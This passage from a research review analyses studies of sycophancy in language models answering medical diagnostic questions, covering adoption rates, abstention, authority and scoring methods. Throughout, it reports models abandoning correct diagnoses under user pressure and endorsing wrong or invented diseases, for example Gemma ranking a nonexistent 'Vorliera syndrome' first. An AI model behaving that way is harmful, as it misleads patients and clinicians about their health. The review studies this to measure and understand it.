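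The model-by-model results come from the economics questions, so they describe deference to economists, not to physicians. Authority made Mistral and Qwen switch more often even at zero entropy, but it did not make their switching rise faster with uncertainty. In GPT-5.4, it increased switching mainly where the model was already uncertain. In Olmo, it increased switching at zero entropy and also made switching rise faster with uncertainty. GPT-5.4's pattern is the closest to Bayes' rule, under which a more reliable source should change the leading answer mostly when the alternatives were already close.

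### Being unable to rule an answer out

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger link with knowledge in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, a study of logic puzzles. They tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. A puzzle might give clues about several neighbours and ask which pet the Danish one owns. After the model answered, the user insisted on a wrong answer for three turns.

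Each puzzle appeared in 13 conversations that differed only in how the user applied pressure. For each conversation, Yang and colleagues judged whether the model could solve the puzzle by looking at its first answers in the other 12, before any pressure. Models ended up with the user's answer in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) on hard puzzles they solved at least 80% of the time, and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) on hard puzzles they solved at most 20% of the time.

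Yang and colleagues classified the puzzles by accuracy, so a model that made the same mistake every time counted as unable to solve the puzzle, whereas it would have counted as certain if they had used entropy. That may partly explain why the difference is tenfold here and much smaller in MUSE, though puzzles and diagnoses are very different tasks.

A model can fail to find the right answer and still reject a wrong one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the test's systems of simultaneous equations, but it held the user's wrong solution at the end of only 1.2% of those conversations. A wrong solution is easy to detect by substituting its numbers into one of the equations. Wrong answers to the logic puzzles could be harder to rule out. Across all eight models, the adoption rate was 6.4% for wrong answers that a single clue contradicted and 48.0% for those that took 12 or 16 clues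 to rule out.

A model that knows too little about both the patient's disease and the one the user suggests is like a model facing a 16-clue puzzle.

Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at their maximum reasoning setting. At that setting, the models solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's answer to any of them. Without reasoning, Sonnet had adopted it in 19.2% of conversations and Luna in 12.5%. Reasoning may help less with patients' cases, because a puzzle contains everything the model needs to solve it. More reasoning can help a model use what it has learned about a rare disease, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

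The study included a few clinical questions, all on mental health. On 12 simple facts, such as the number of the US crisis line, no model adopted the user's wrong answer in more than 5.8% of conversations. Models seldom switch when a fact is clearly within their knowledge and they can check the user's claim against it. The 29.0% rate in MUSE comes from much harder questions, mostly older models and a different format, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rate for answers within a model's knowledge.

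### When a model says it has no answer

MUSE always gives the model a diagnosis to defend. A model with a knowledge gap might instead abstain, which means responding that it has no answer. In *Stop Listening to Me!* (March 2026), Guo and colleagues studied how models respond to a suggestion after abstaining.

The researchers tested 17 models on three sets of questions: MedQA, MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and JAMA Clinical Challenge, which uses real, often difficult cases from a medical journal. Their "stick-or-switch" test breaks each multiple-choice question into a series of choices between two answers. In one version, the model first chooses between the correct diagnosis and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong diagnosis and the option to stick or switch. This repeats until there are no more wrong diagnoses to offer.

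The other version replaces the correct diagnosis with "None of the above", which serves as the test's form of abstention. Strictly speaking, choosing it means claiming that the offered diagnosis is wrong, which is a stronger claim than "I don't know".

The researchers measured survival, the share of all questions on which a model chose correctly at first and then kept its answer through every wrong suggestion. They also tested flexibility by offering a model either the correct diagnosis or another wrong one after it had rejected one wrong diagnosis by choosing "None of the above". The table gives results for the JAMA cases.

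| Model | Keeps the correct diagnosis | Keeps abstaining | Leaves abstention for a wrong diagnosis | Leaves abstention for the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.2% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 19.2% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 60.2% | 19.2% | 46.9% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 37.8% | 25.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.9% | 38.2% | 21.6% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 40.9% | 13.2% | 47.3% | 84.3% |
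| Qwen-3 32B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 38.9% | 19.8% | 47.7% | 70.6% |

(The paper's discussion gives some of the switching rates for MedQA, but its full table lists them under JAMA.)

On average, models kept the correct diagnosis about twice as often as they kept abstaining. Both versions used the same cases and models, so gaps in medical knowledge can't explain the difference by themselves. Models may switch less often once they have given a specific diagnosis. They may also tend to avoid choosing "None of the above". Either way, a model that gives no diagnosis for a rare case may be more likely to adopt a user's diagnosis than one that has guessed.

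#### Blind switching

Guo and colleagues use the term "blind switching" for when a model that first abstained adopts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. On the JAMA cases, Qwen-3 32B switched to 47.2% of the right suggestions and the same share of the wrong ones. Across the three question sets, the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models adopted about half of all suggestions, right or wrong.

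These results look like guessing. On the JAMA cases and MedMCQA, which have four options per question, a model had to choose correctly three times in a row to keep the correct diagnosis. Tossing a coin each time would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the three models succeeded 12.8% to 13.5% of the time. They answered 54% to 70% of the same questions correctly when all the options appeared together. A model that always agreed would have taken almost every suggestion, so taking about half of them is better evidence that the format confused these models than that they deferred.

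Guo and colleagues' table shows a more mixed pattern than their statement that most of the models tended towards blind switching. On the JAMA cases, six of the 17 models switched about as often for wrong suggestions as for right ones, with rates within ten percentage points of each other. These were the three Qwen-3 models and three very small ones with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The others distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones to some degree, though many still accepted wrong ones about half the time.

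When a model abstains at first and then adopts a doctor's suggestion, the switch is often weak evidence at best that the suggestion is right. If half of all suggestions are right, the ones GPT-5.2 adopts after abstaining are right about 82% of the time. The figure is 61% for Llama-3.1 70B and 50% for Qwen-3 32B, so a switch by Qwen-3 32B gives the doctor no new information about whether the suggestion is right.

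Larger models were sometimes worse at resisting wrong suggestions after abstaining. Llama-3.1 70B switched from abstaining to a wrong suggested diagnosis in 59.7% of the JAMA cases, compared with 21.6% for the 8B version. The 70B model was also far more likely to adopt a correct suggestion. However, a switch by the 8B model was better evidence that the suggestion was correct, because it was 2.4 times as likely to adopt a correct suggestion as a wrong one, compared with 1.6 times for the 70B model. Size had the opposite effect in the Gemma-3 family, where the smallest model adopted 76.2% of wrong diagnoses and the largest adopted 47.3%.

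Abstention is also an unreliable sign of a knowledge gap. When Tran let Qwen2.5-7B abstain on general-knowledge questions, the model abstained on 94% of those it had answered wrongly twice, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. An experiment that treated every abstention as ignorance would misclassify many questions the model could answer.

### More switching on clear questions than on ambiguous cases

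Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* that models switched less often on ambiguous cases than on questions with a clear answer. If uncertainty makes models switch, the reverse should presumably be true. The researchers tested ten models on 897 diagnostic cases from MedCaseReasoning, which the models answered in their own words, and on 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, which ask whether a research abstract supports a conclusion and can be answered yes, no or maybe.

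After the first answer, a simulated user pushed back four times. The user first expressed mild confusion, then repeated the objection or raised a related misconception, then gave a personal counterexample, and finally questioned the AI's credibility. Another model, o4-mini, wrote these messages and judged after each reply whether the answer had flipped.

Kim and colleagues introduced a measure they call Resistance. It is the share of cases in which the model has not yet flipped after a given number of pushbacks:

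Resistance after pushback t = cases with no flip up to and including t ÷ all cases

If a model switches its answer in 20 of 100 cases after the first pushback and in 10 more after the second, Resistance is 80% and then 70%. A case in which the model has switched stays out of the count even if the model later returns to its first answer. Reporting Resistance after each pushback shows when models switch, which an average would not show. The table gives Resistance after all four pushbacks.

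| Model | Diagnostic cases | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-5 kept its first answer in five of every six diagnostic cases but in about one in six PubMedQA questions. The other OpenAI models and the Gemini models also kept their first answers much more often on the diagnostic cases than on PubMedQA.

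The Claude models are exceptions to the claim in Kim and colleagues' abstract that all the models gave way more easily on the clear questions. Haiku 4.5 resisted better on PubMedQA than on the diagnostic cases throughout. Sonnet 4.5 did too after each of the first three pushbacks, but after the fourth its PubMedQA score fell slightly below its diagnostic score. The comparison is less clean for these two models because the researchers gave them different instructions after they refused many PubMedQA questions. The new instructions told them to judge only the evidence in each question's abstract.

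### Format, scoring and behaviour

Kim and colleagues' result would contradict MUSE only if their models were more certain about PubMedQA than about the diagnostic cases. The researchers didn't measure the models' uncertainty, and the models may have been quite unsure about the PubMedQA questions even though the answer key is clear. The accuracy of their first answers on PubMedQA ranged from 40.0% for GPT-4.1 to 75.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

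On PubMedQA, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct first answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. If correct answers reflect better knowledge, it should have abandoned them less often. The answer "maybe" could explain this pattern. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, although it is seldom the correct answer in PubMedQA. A model that did this would keep many wrong answers without being confident in them.

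#### The effect of answer format

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to format. They argue that when only three answers are possible, every objection directly targets one of them, while a model writing freely can qualify and defend its diagnosis. Tran's findings suggest, more specifically, that models move towards an answer when the user names it. In Tran's tests, a challenge that named no alternative made answers less stable but didn't push them in any particular direction. A user who disputes a "yes" has practically named the alternative, while one who doubts a diagnosis of sarcoidosis leaves the model with hundreds of other diseases to choose from.

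Asking for a free-text diagnosis does little to stop models from adopting a disease the user names. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the findings of 1,035 cases over several turns, with and without answer options. The models were right 76.9% of the time with options and 57.0% without. The researchers then presented a wrong diagnosis to models that had answered without options. On the MedQA cases, average accuracy fell from 55.8% without advice to 29.8% when the researchers attributed the wrong diagnosis to experienced clinicians. Models could abstain, but they more often replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one than with an abstention.

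Fang and colleagues didn't give the same wrong advice to models answering with options, so their study can't show which format makes models switch more often. It does show how much a list of options can make a model appear to know more than it does.

The low switch rates in another study of free-text answers may reflect the models' knowledge of the subjects as well as any protection from the format. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) challenged five open-weight models on 500 medical questions and counted how often they abandoned a correct answer for the user's false claim. When the models had no reference answer to rely on, they did so 7.8% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for Mistral-Small-24B and 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, far below the average zero-entropy switch rate in MUSE. The questions came from health information pages of the US National Institutes of Health, and Ping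 and colleagues kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct. Both choices favour subjects that the models know well.

In that study, whether a model gave way depended more on the question than on the model. The odds of giving way were about 16 times as high on a question where models were unusually likely to do so as on an average question, and 5.6 times as high for an unusually compliant model as for an average one. A single rate for "free text" or "multiple choice" therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

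#### The effect of scoring

Kim and colleagues also defined a flip differently for their two question sets. On PubMedQA, any change between "yes", "no" and "maybe" counted, including a move from "yes" to "maybe". On the diagnostic cases, the judge checked whether the new diagnosis contradicted or opposed the original, so a model that kept its diagnosis but became much less sure of it might well not count as having flipped. This difference alone would make models look more resistant on the diagnostic cases.

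The measured flip rate also depends on which model decides what counts as a contradiction. When Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 500 of the diagnostic cases, it found fewer flips than o4-mini did for every model, but the ranking of the companies stayed the same.

Counting a model's first switch to the user's answer can give a much higher rate than counting final answers. On the hard puzzles in Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the user's answer as its final answer in 12.5% of conversations but endorsed it at some point in 59.8%. Resistance would count all of the 59.8% as failures. That is reasonable if a patient may stop reading after the first concession, but the resulting rate can't be compared directly with one based on final answers.

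Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the user's suggestion. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, tried to remove these changes from their results on medical multiple-choice questions. They took the share of initially correct answers that a model abandoned for the suggested one and subtracted an estimate of random switching, based on how often the model switched to other wrong options. In one test of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction reduced the rate from 17% to zero.

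That correction seems too large. In Christophe and colleagues' own figures, the Llama model switched to the suggested option about four times as often as to either of the other wrong options, which wouldn't happen if its changes were purely random. Subtracting only the rate of switching to one of those other options would leave about 13%. The same conversations can give a rate of 17%, 13% or zero, depending on the formula.

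Neither MUSE nor the study by Kim and colleagues makes such a correction. In MUSE, a model that would have changed its first answer anyway can switch only to the suggestion, so a random change counts as an adoption. This is most likely when entropy is high, because the model's first answer may then be one it rarely gives.

#### What remains

Question format and scoring could explain much of the difference between Kim and colleagues' two sets of results, but not the differences between models tested on the same cases with the same judge. After one mild expression of confusion, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 99.1% of its diagnoses and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 41.2%. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers left extended reasoning off for the Claude models. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that some models gave up diagnoses much more readily than others, regardless of what they knew about the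 disease.

The evidence that uncertainty increases switching is therefore fairly good, though the size of the increase ranges from almost nothing to tenfold across models and tasks. Kim and colleagues' finding isn't strong evidence against this, because their question sets differed in subject, format and scoring, and nobody knows how sure the models were. A fair test would present the same cases with and without answer options, measure the model's uncertainty in each format, and use the same suggestion and definition of a switch in both.

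## How the user's role and the suggested diagnosis change adoption

How often models adopt a suggested diagnosis depends on the diagnosis and on who suggests it. Users range from frightened patients to specialists, and they suggest everything from nearly correct diagnoses to diseases that don't exist. In October 2026, Manoranjan and colleagues published an experiment that varied what a patient believed separately from how the patient argued for it.

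As described earlier, the model lists five diagnoses for a case, and a simulated patient then presses a belief for three turns without adding symptoms. Each patient held one of five beliefs:

- the correct diagnosis
- a close distractor, taken from the wrong answer options that came with the case
- an unrelated disease that shares no recorded symptoms with the case
- an unrelated organ, such as the gallbladder in a patient with an infected heart muscle
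- an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome"

An emergency physician on the team checked 350 cases and found seven in which the "unrelated" disease was closer to the correct diagnosis than intended. The team tested seven open-weight models, plus Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then the free versions of two popular chatbots. All nine ran with reasoning turned off.

### Wrong diagnoses, plausible and invented

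By the end of the conversation, models had adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time on average. In another 19.5% of conversations, they had switched to a third diagnosis. The adoption rate was 32.1% for close distractors, which leaves an average of about 19% for unrelated and invented diseases. (These figures leave out the patients who blamed an organ, since an organ isn't a diagnosis that a model can adopt.)

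Eight of the nine models adopted close distractors more often than far-fetched diagnoses. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction. The rate for close distractors needs correcting for switches that would have happened without the suggestion.

Invented diseases need no such correction, because no model would come up with "Vorliera syndrome" by itself. Gemma-3-27B adopted invented diseases in 50.0% of conversations and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, in 26.2%. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

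In one conversation, Gemma spoke with a 60-year-old man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years. He was short of breath, and his chest X-ray showed scarring and calcified lymph nodes. Gemma correctly ranked silicosis first, with the top confidence rating of 5. The patient replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether he might have Vorliera syndrome instead. Gemma then ranked "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)" first. By the end of the conversation, it rated that diagnosis 5 and silicosis 2.

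In that answer, Gemma attached the invented name to a real lung disease. It often added such descriptions, and a scorer that only matched the text of the names would have put its adoption rate for invented diseases on the MedQA cases 17.8 percentage points lower. Gemma may have treated the name as an unfamiliar synonym. Even so, the answer would appear to the patient to confirm a nonexistent disease, and it would rank the correct diagnosis lower.

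Ignorance of a suggested disease apparently made four of the seven open-weight models more likely to adopt it, since they adopted invented diseases more often than real but unrelated ones. A model can use what it has learned about a real disease to recognize that the symptoms don't fit, but it has no such information about an invented one. Claude Sonnet 5 presumably rejected the suggestion because the name was unfamiliar. This is sensible when the disease is invented, but it could also lead a model to reject a real disease that was missing from its training data, such as VEXAS syndrome for a model trained before 2020.

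### Correct suggestions

Models that resisted wrong suggestions could also resist right ones. When the patient named the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 6.7% of MedQA conversations, compared with 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this difference arose because Sonnet had fewer mistakes to correct. But even among conversations that began with a wrong diagnosis, Sonnet switched to the correct one in about 17%, compared with about 73% for Llama.

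Llama's tendency to accept corrections does little to help a patient, because it adopted close distractors almost as often as correct diagnoses. The gap between the two rates was 4.9 percentage points for Llama and 1.4 for Gemma. Mistral-7B adopted invented diseases (20.7%) slightly more often than correct diagnoses (19.7%).

Across all the wrong suggestions, models moved from an incorrect diagnosis to the correct one in only 0.9% of MedQA conversations, so when they switched to a diagnosis that was neither their own nor the user's, it was rarely right. They also abandoned many correct diagnoses. When the patient pressed a close distractor, Sonnet kept 79.4% of its correct diagnoses and Gemma kept 17.7%.

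Sonnet kept only 75.0% of its correct diagnoses even when the patient also believed the correct diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that the simulated patients caused this. One type of patient argues against any diagnosis the model makes, even one the patient believes. The figures for correct suggestions therefore include some conversations in which the patient both proposed the right answer and argued against it.

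### Patients who say their disease is rare

The team wrote instructions for four patient personas who each named a diagnosis. The first was anxious after reading about the disease online. The second couldn't face the model's diagnosis and wanted a more manageable one. The third said other AI systems had given a different answer, and the fourth claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing.

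Models adopted the user's wrong diagnosis most often when the user was a patient who claimed a rare disease. They did so in 43.0% of these conversations on average, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three personas. With this patient, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest, at 9.3%.

The 43.0% is the adoption rate for the persona who said that the disease was rare, not the rate for rare diseases. Every persona presented the same cases, so both the patient's true disease and the suggested one could be common. Saying that a disease is rare could affect even a model with no knowledge gap.

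It also varied several other things at once. This patient describes months of research, complains that automated systems only ever give the most common diagnosis, and finally cites outside support, any of which could have influenced the models. The complaint about common diagnoses is a plausible cause because it directly challenges the model's first answer. On average, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 85.7% of conversations with this persona, about twice as often as they adopted the patient's belief.

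Some of that shift may be reasonable. A patient who has seen many doctors without getting an answer is more likely to have a rare disease than a patient with new symptoms, because doctors have had more chances to find a common cause. The researchers told the simulated patient not to add any medical history, but a long illness and repeated dismissals are a kind of medical history. That history could justify giving more weight to rare diseases in general, but not adopting a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms or a disease that doesn't exist.

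### Doubt without another diagnosis

There were also two control personas. One accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, while the other expressed vague doubt ("Are you sure?") without naming an alternative. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis had changed by the end and how often each model's first diagnosis was correct on MedQA.

| Model | First diagnosis correct | Changed after practical questions | Changed after vague doubt | Changed after a close distractor |
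|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 7.9% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0% | 5.5% | 42.9% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.8% | 17.5% | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 46.4% | 4.7% | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.8% | 8.6% | 48.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.4% | 20.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.2% | 6.2% | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 16.1% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
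| Mistral-7B | 19.9% | 59.8% | 76.4% | 59.5% |

Vague doubt changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, about 49 percentage points more than practical questions did. For every model except MedGemma, vague doubt also changed the diagnosis more often than pressure to accept a close distractor did.

When a user names a diagnosis, the model can compare it with the case and keep its own answer if that fits better. If the user only says that the answer feels wrong, the model has nothing to compare and can satisfy them only by ranking a different diagnosis first. This fits Tran's finding that unspecific challenges make a model's answers less stable. Manoranjan and colleagues conclude that models respond more to the pushback than to the content of the user's belief.

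A patient's vague feeling is very weak evidence about which disease they have, so most of these changes look like sycophancy. A knowledge gap about the suggested disease can't explain them, because no one suggested a disease. A gap about the patient's actual disease still could, if it left the model unsure of its answer.

However, knowledge doesn't explain much of the difference between models. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B got about the same number of first diagnoses right, but vague doubt changed Llama's answer 78.6% of the time and Qwen's 48.2%. MedGemma was six percentage points more accurate than Gemma but changed its answer less than half as often. Its medical training seems to have changed how it responds to patients as well as what it knows.

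When the patient named a wrong diagnosis or organ, every model except Gemma made at least 70% of its changes in leading diagnosis after just one objection. Repetition mattered more for Gemma, which had changed its leading diagnosis in 38.4% of conversations after one objection and in 71.0% after three.

### How far confidence protected a diagnosis

Models were less likely to drop diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5, but they still dropped many of them. When the patient named a wrong diagnosis or organ, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 18.9% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 and 27.0% of the others. Gemma dropped 66.0% of those it had rated 5 and 82.1% of the others. The ratings barely predicted which diagnoses a model would drop, partly because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5.

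Manoranjan and colleagues therefore also estimated certainty from the internal probabilities of six open-weight models. Before the model had written anything, they calculated how likely it was to continue the case with each of several candidate diagnoses, and they measured certainty as the leading diagnosis's share of the total. The table shows how often the models dropped their leading diagnosis on MedQA in the fifth of conversations where they were least certain and the fifth where they were most certain.

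| What the patient did | Least certain | Most certain |
|---|---|---|
| Asked practical questions | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| Expressed vague doubt | 75.3% | 46.0% |
| Named a wrong diagnosis or organ | 48.9% | 40.7% |

Models changed their uncertain diagnoses somewhat more often in the last row, but this may be because those diagnoses were already less stable when the patient didn't disagree (first row). If 12.9% of the least certain diagnoses would have changed anyway, the patient's belief changed 36.0 of the remaining 87.1 percentage points, or about 41%. For the most certain diagnoses, the same calculation gives 38.7 out of 98.0, or about 39%. After this correction, the patient's belief had nearly the same effect on certain and uncertain diagnoses.

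The calculation is crude because it uses averages across models, and the models could replace a dropped diagnosis with a third one instead of the patient's. Still, it's a reason for caution about the 10.6-point difference between certain and uncertain answers in MUSE, which may also include answers that would have changed without a suggestion. By contrast, after the same correction, vague doubt changed about 72% of the least certain diagnoses and 45% of the most certain ones, so uncertainty seems to have made models more vulnerable to vague doubt.

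### Doctors who share their own list

A doctor's opinion should usually carry more weight than a patient's under Bayes' rule. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a doctor's opinion on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran eight models in 21 versions, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did, and repeated each case 20 times.

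Each model first listed the likely diagnoses without help. In separate runs, it also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, which included the correct diagnosis. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from that list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. They instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

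The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every version improved. The misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points on average. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

These two averages don't show that good advice has four times the effect of bad advice. A model could benefit from the expert's list just by copying the correct diagnosis. The misleading list left that diagnosis out but didn't single out a wrong one, so a model did worse when it dropped the correct diagnosis or failed to think of it. The results also count the correct diagnosis wherever it appears in a list of three to seven, so they aren't adoption rates.

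#### Content steering

Lopez and colleagues call this influence "content steering", meaning that a model includes more of the clinician's diagnoses or recommendations in its answer than it would have alone. If a doctor lists five diagnoses, and the model names two of them on its own but four after seeing the list, the overlap has risen by 40 percentage points. Subtracting the unaided overlap serves the same purpose as the baseline in excess adoption.

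With the expert's list, the average increase in overlap ranged from 10.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro with low reasoning to 48.5 for Qwen3-80B without reasoning. Overlap also increased with lists that clinicians had written in an earlier trial. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 8.3% of its answers without the clinician's list and 79.4% with it.

Lopez and colleagues distinguish content steering from sycophancy because a doctor can see when a model openly agrees, but may not recognise their own ideas in what looks like an independent analysis. The distinction matters most when the doctor wants a second opinion. If a doctor has missed hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis and the model returns a similar list of diagnoses that also omits it, the doctor may take this as confirmation.

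#### Stating uncertainty

A doctor can reduce this risk by admitting doubt. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with a note before the clinician's list saying that the clinician was not confident in it. The misleading list alone reduced how often GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the note eliminated the drop for both GPT-5 and Gemini. Sonnet included the correct diagnosis 70.5% of the time unaided, 67.3% with the misleading list, and 73.0% with the note added.

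The models still benefited from the expert's list when the expert said they were unsure. Simple deference would probably have weakened with the expert's confidence, so the list may have helped mainly by naming diseases that the models could check against the case. The statement did less to restore the correct diagnosis to first place, and for GPT-5 and Gemini it made little or no difference to that ranking.

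### Arguing for one diagnosis

In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the clinician argue for a single diagnosis, which is closer to adoption as this report defines it. They used conversations in which the model's list already included the correct diagnosis, and asked the model to choose one diagnosis. The clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or gave five reasons for a plausible wrong diagnosis if it had chosen correctly.

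| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B accepted almost any diagnosis the clinician suggested. With reasoning, GPT-5 and Qwen3 became much less likely to accept the clinician's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-5 with high reasoning rejected nearly three quarters of the correct diagnoses, which is a serious drawback if the clinician is a specialist who has recognised a rare disease.

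When GPT-5 did switch, however, reasoning made its new diagnosis more likely to be correct. If half of all suggestions were right, about 65% of its switches without reasoning would be to the correct diagnosis, compared with 81% with high reasoning. This comparison is rough because the model received correct suggestions only on cases it had got wrong, which were probably harder.

More reasoning also helped GPT-5 and Qwen3 resist the misleading lists. GPT-5 lost 10.4 percentage points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no consistent improvement with more reasoning.

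The plausibility of the suggested diagnosis mattered here, as it did with patients. In 20 of the 21 versions, models switched more often to a strong distractor than to weak ones. But GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the diagnoses that only an inexperienced clinician would consider.

Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for it and 16.5% when the clinician just stated it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an explicit argument more critically and treat a bare statement as a clinician's authoritative judgement, but they didn't test this.

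### A patient's word and a guideline's

A fair comparison of speakers requires patients and authorities to make the same kinds of claim. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison in *MedMisBench*, using 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. After each question, they added a false sentence supporting a wrong answer and attributed it to the patient, to an authority such as a guideline or senior doctor, or to nobody. Across 11 model configurations, the added sentence turned 51.5% of correct answers into wrong ones.

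| Source of the false claim | Average of 11 configurations | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 18.5% | 6.0% | 13.9% |
| Nobody | 65.2% | 55.1% | 84.6% |
| An authority | 69.5% | 47.1% | 94.1% |

On average, citing an authority made a claim only slightly more influential than leaving it unattributed, and for GPT-5.4 it made the claim slightly less influential. Attributing the claim to the patient removed most of its influence on average.

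In MedMisBench, the patient is a person in an exam question, and the model reads, for example, that "the patient is convinced" of something. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, the patient is the user, who repeatedly objects to the model's answer. A model may treat a belief reported in a case as one more fact about the patient, but treat the same belief from a user as something to accommodate. The MedMisBench results therefore don't establish that patients have little influence on chatbots.

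#### The type of claim

Zhou and colleagues also compared types of false claim. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason not to use the right drug, overturned 64.1% of correct answers. False thresholds for test results overturned 60.9%, and irrelevant clinical details overturned only 20.9%. The researchers conclude that formal, rule-like falsehoods are the most damaging.

Much of that contrast may come from who is speaking. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) reused 8,627 of the questions in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. By their counts, the patient is the source of 83% of the irrelevant details but only 21% of the invented exceptions. If only the speaker mattered, this mix of speakers would give rates of roughly 27% for irrelevant details and 58% for invented exceptions. The observed rates of 20.9% and 64.1% are further apart, so the type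 of claim may matter somewhat, but much less than it first appears.

Some of the "false" claims may also have been defensible. A panel of clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 items and found the claim clearly false in 65 of them. The panel judged that in 34 of the 89, the model had given a wrong answer, relied on the claim, and created a risk of serious harm.

Models kept more of their correct answers when the prompt also included the truth. In another version of the test, the prompt contained a true statement for the correct option and false ones for all the others. Models then abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers instead of 51.5%. A real user is more likely to present only one side.

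#### Naming the answer

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the false medical claims with bare assertions, such as "The correct answer is D." With no added sentence, GPT-5.4 chose the targeted wrong answer 5.2% of the time. The false medical claim raised this to 21.5% and the bare assertion to 48.6%. Two open-weight models showed the same pattern at higher rates. When the added sentence supported the correct answer, all three models chose that answer more than 88% of the time.

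The bare assertion may have had a stronger effect because it names the answer, whereas the model has to infer an answer from the false claim. By contrast, the clinicians in the study by Lopez and colleagues always named a diagnosis, with or without reasons. An unexplained "The correct answer is D" at the end of an exam question also resembles an answer key, and a real answer key would be reliable evidence.

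The bare assertion had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 when it was attributed to a patient. In that case it raised the share of answers that matched the wrong suggestion by 4 percentage points, compared with 53 when no source was named and 71 when the source was an authority. The patient wording is odd, though, because patients don't normally state which answer letter is correct.

Random variation explains little of this. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one of the open-weight models, had answered correctly, and asked them again without any added sentence. The model answered wrongly 20.5% of the time, but chose the wrong answer that the researchers planned to suggest only 5.2% of the time. After the bare assertion, it chose that answer 86.0% of the time, an excess of about 81 percentage points.

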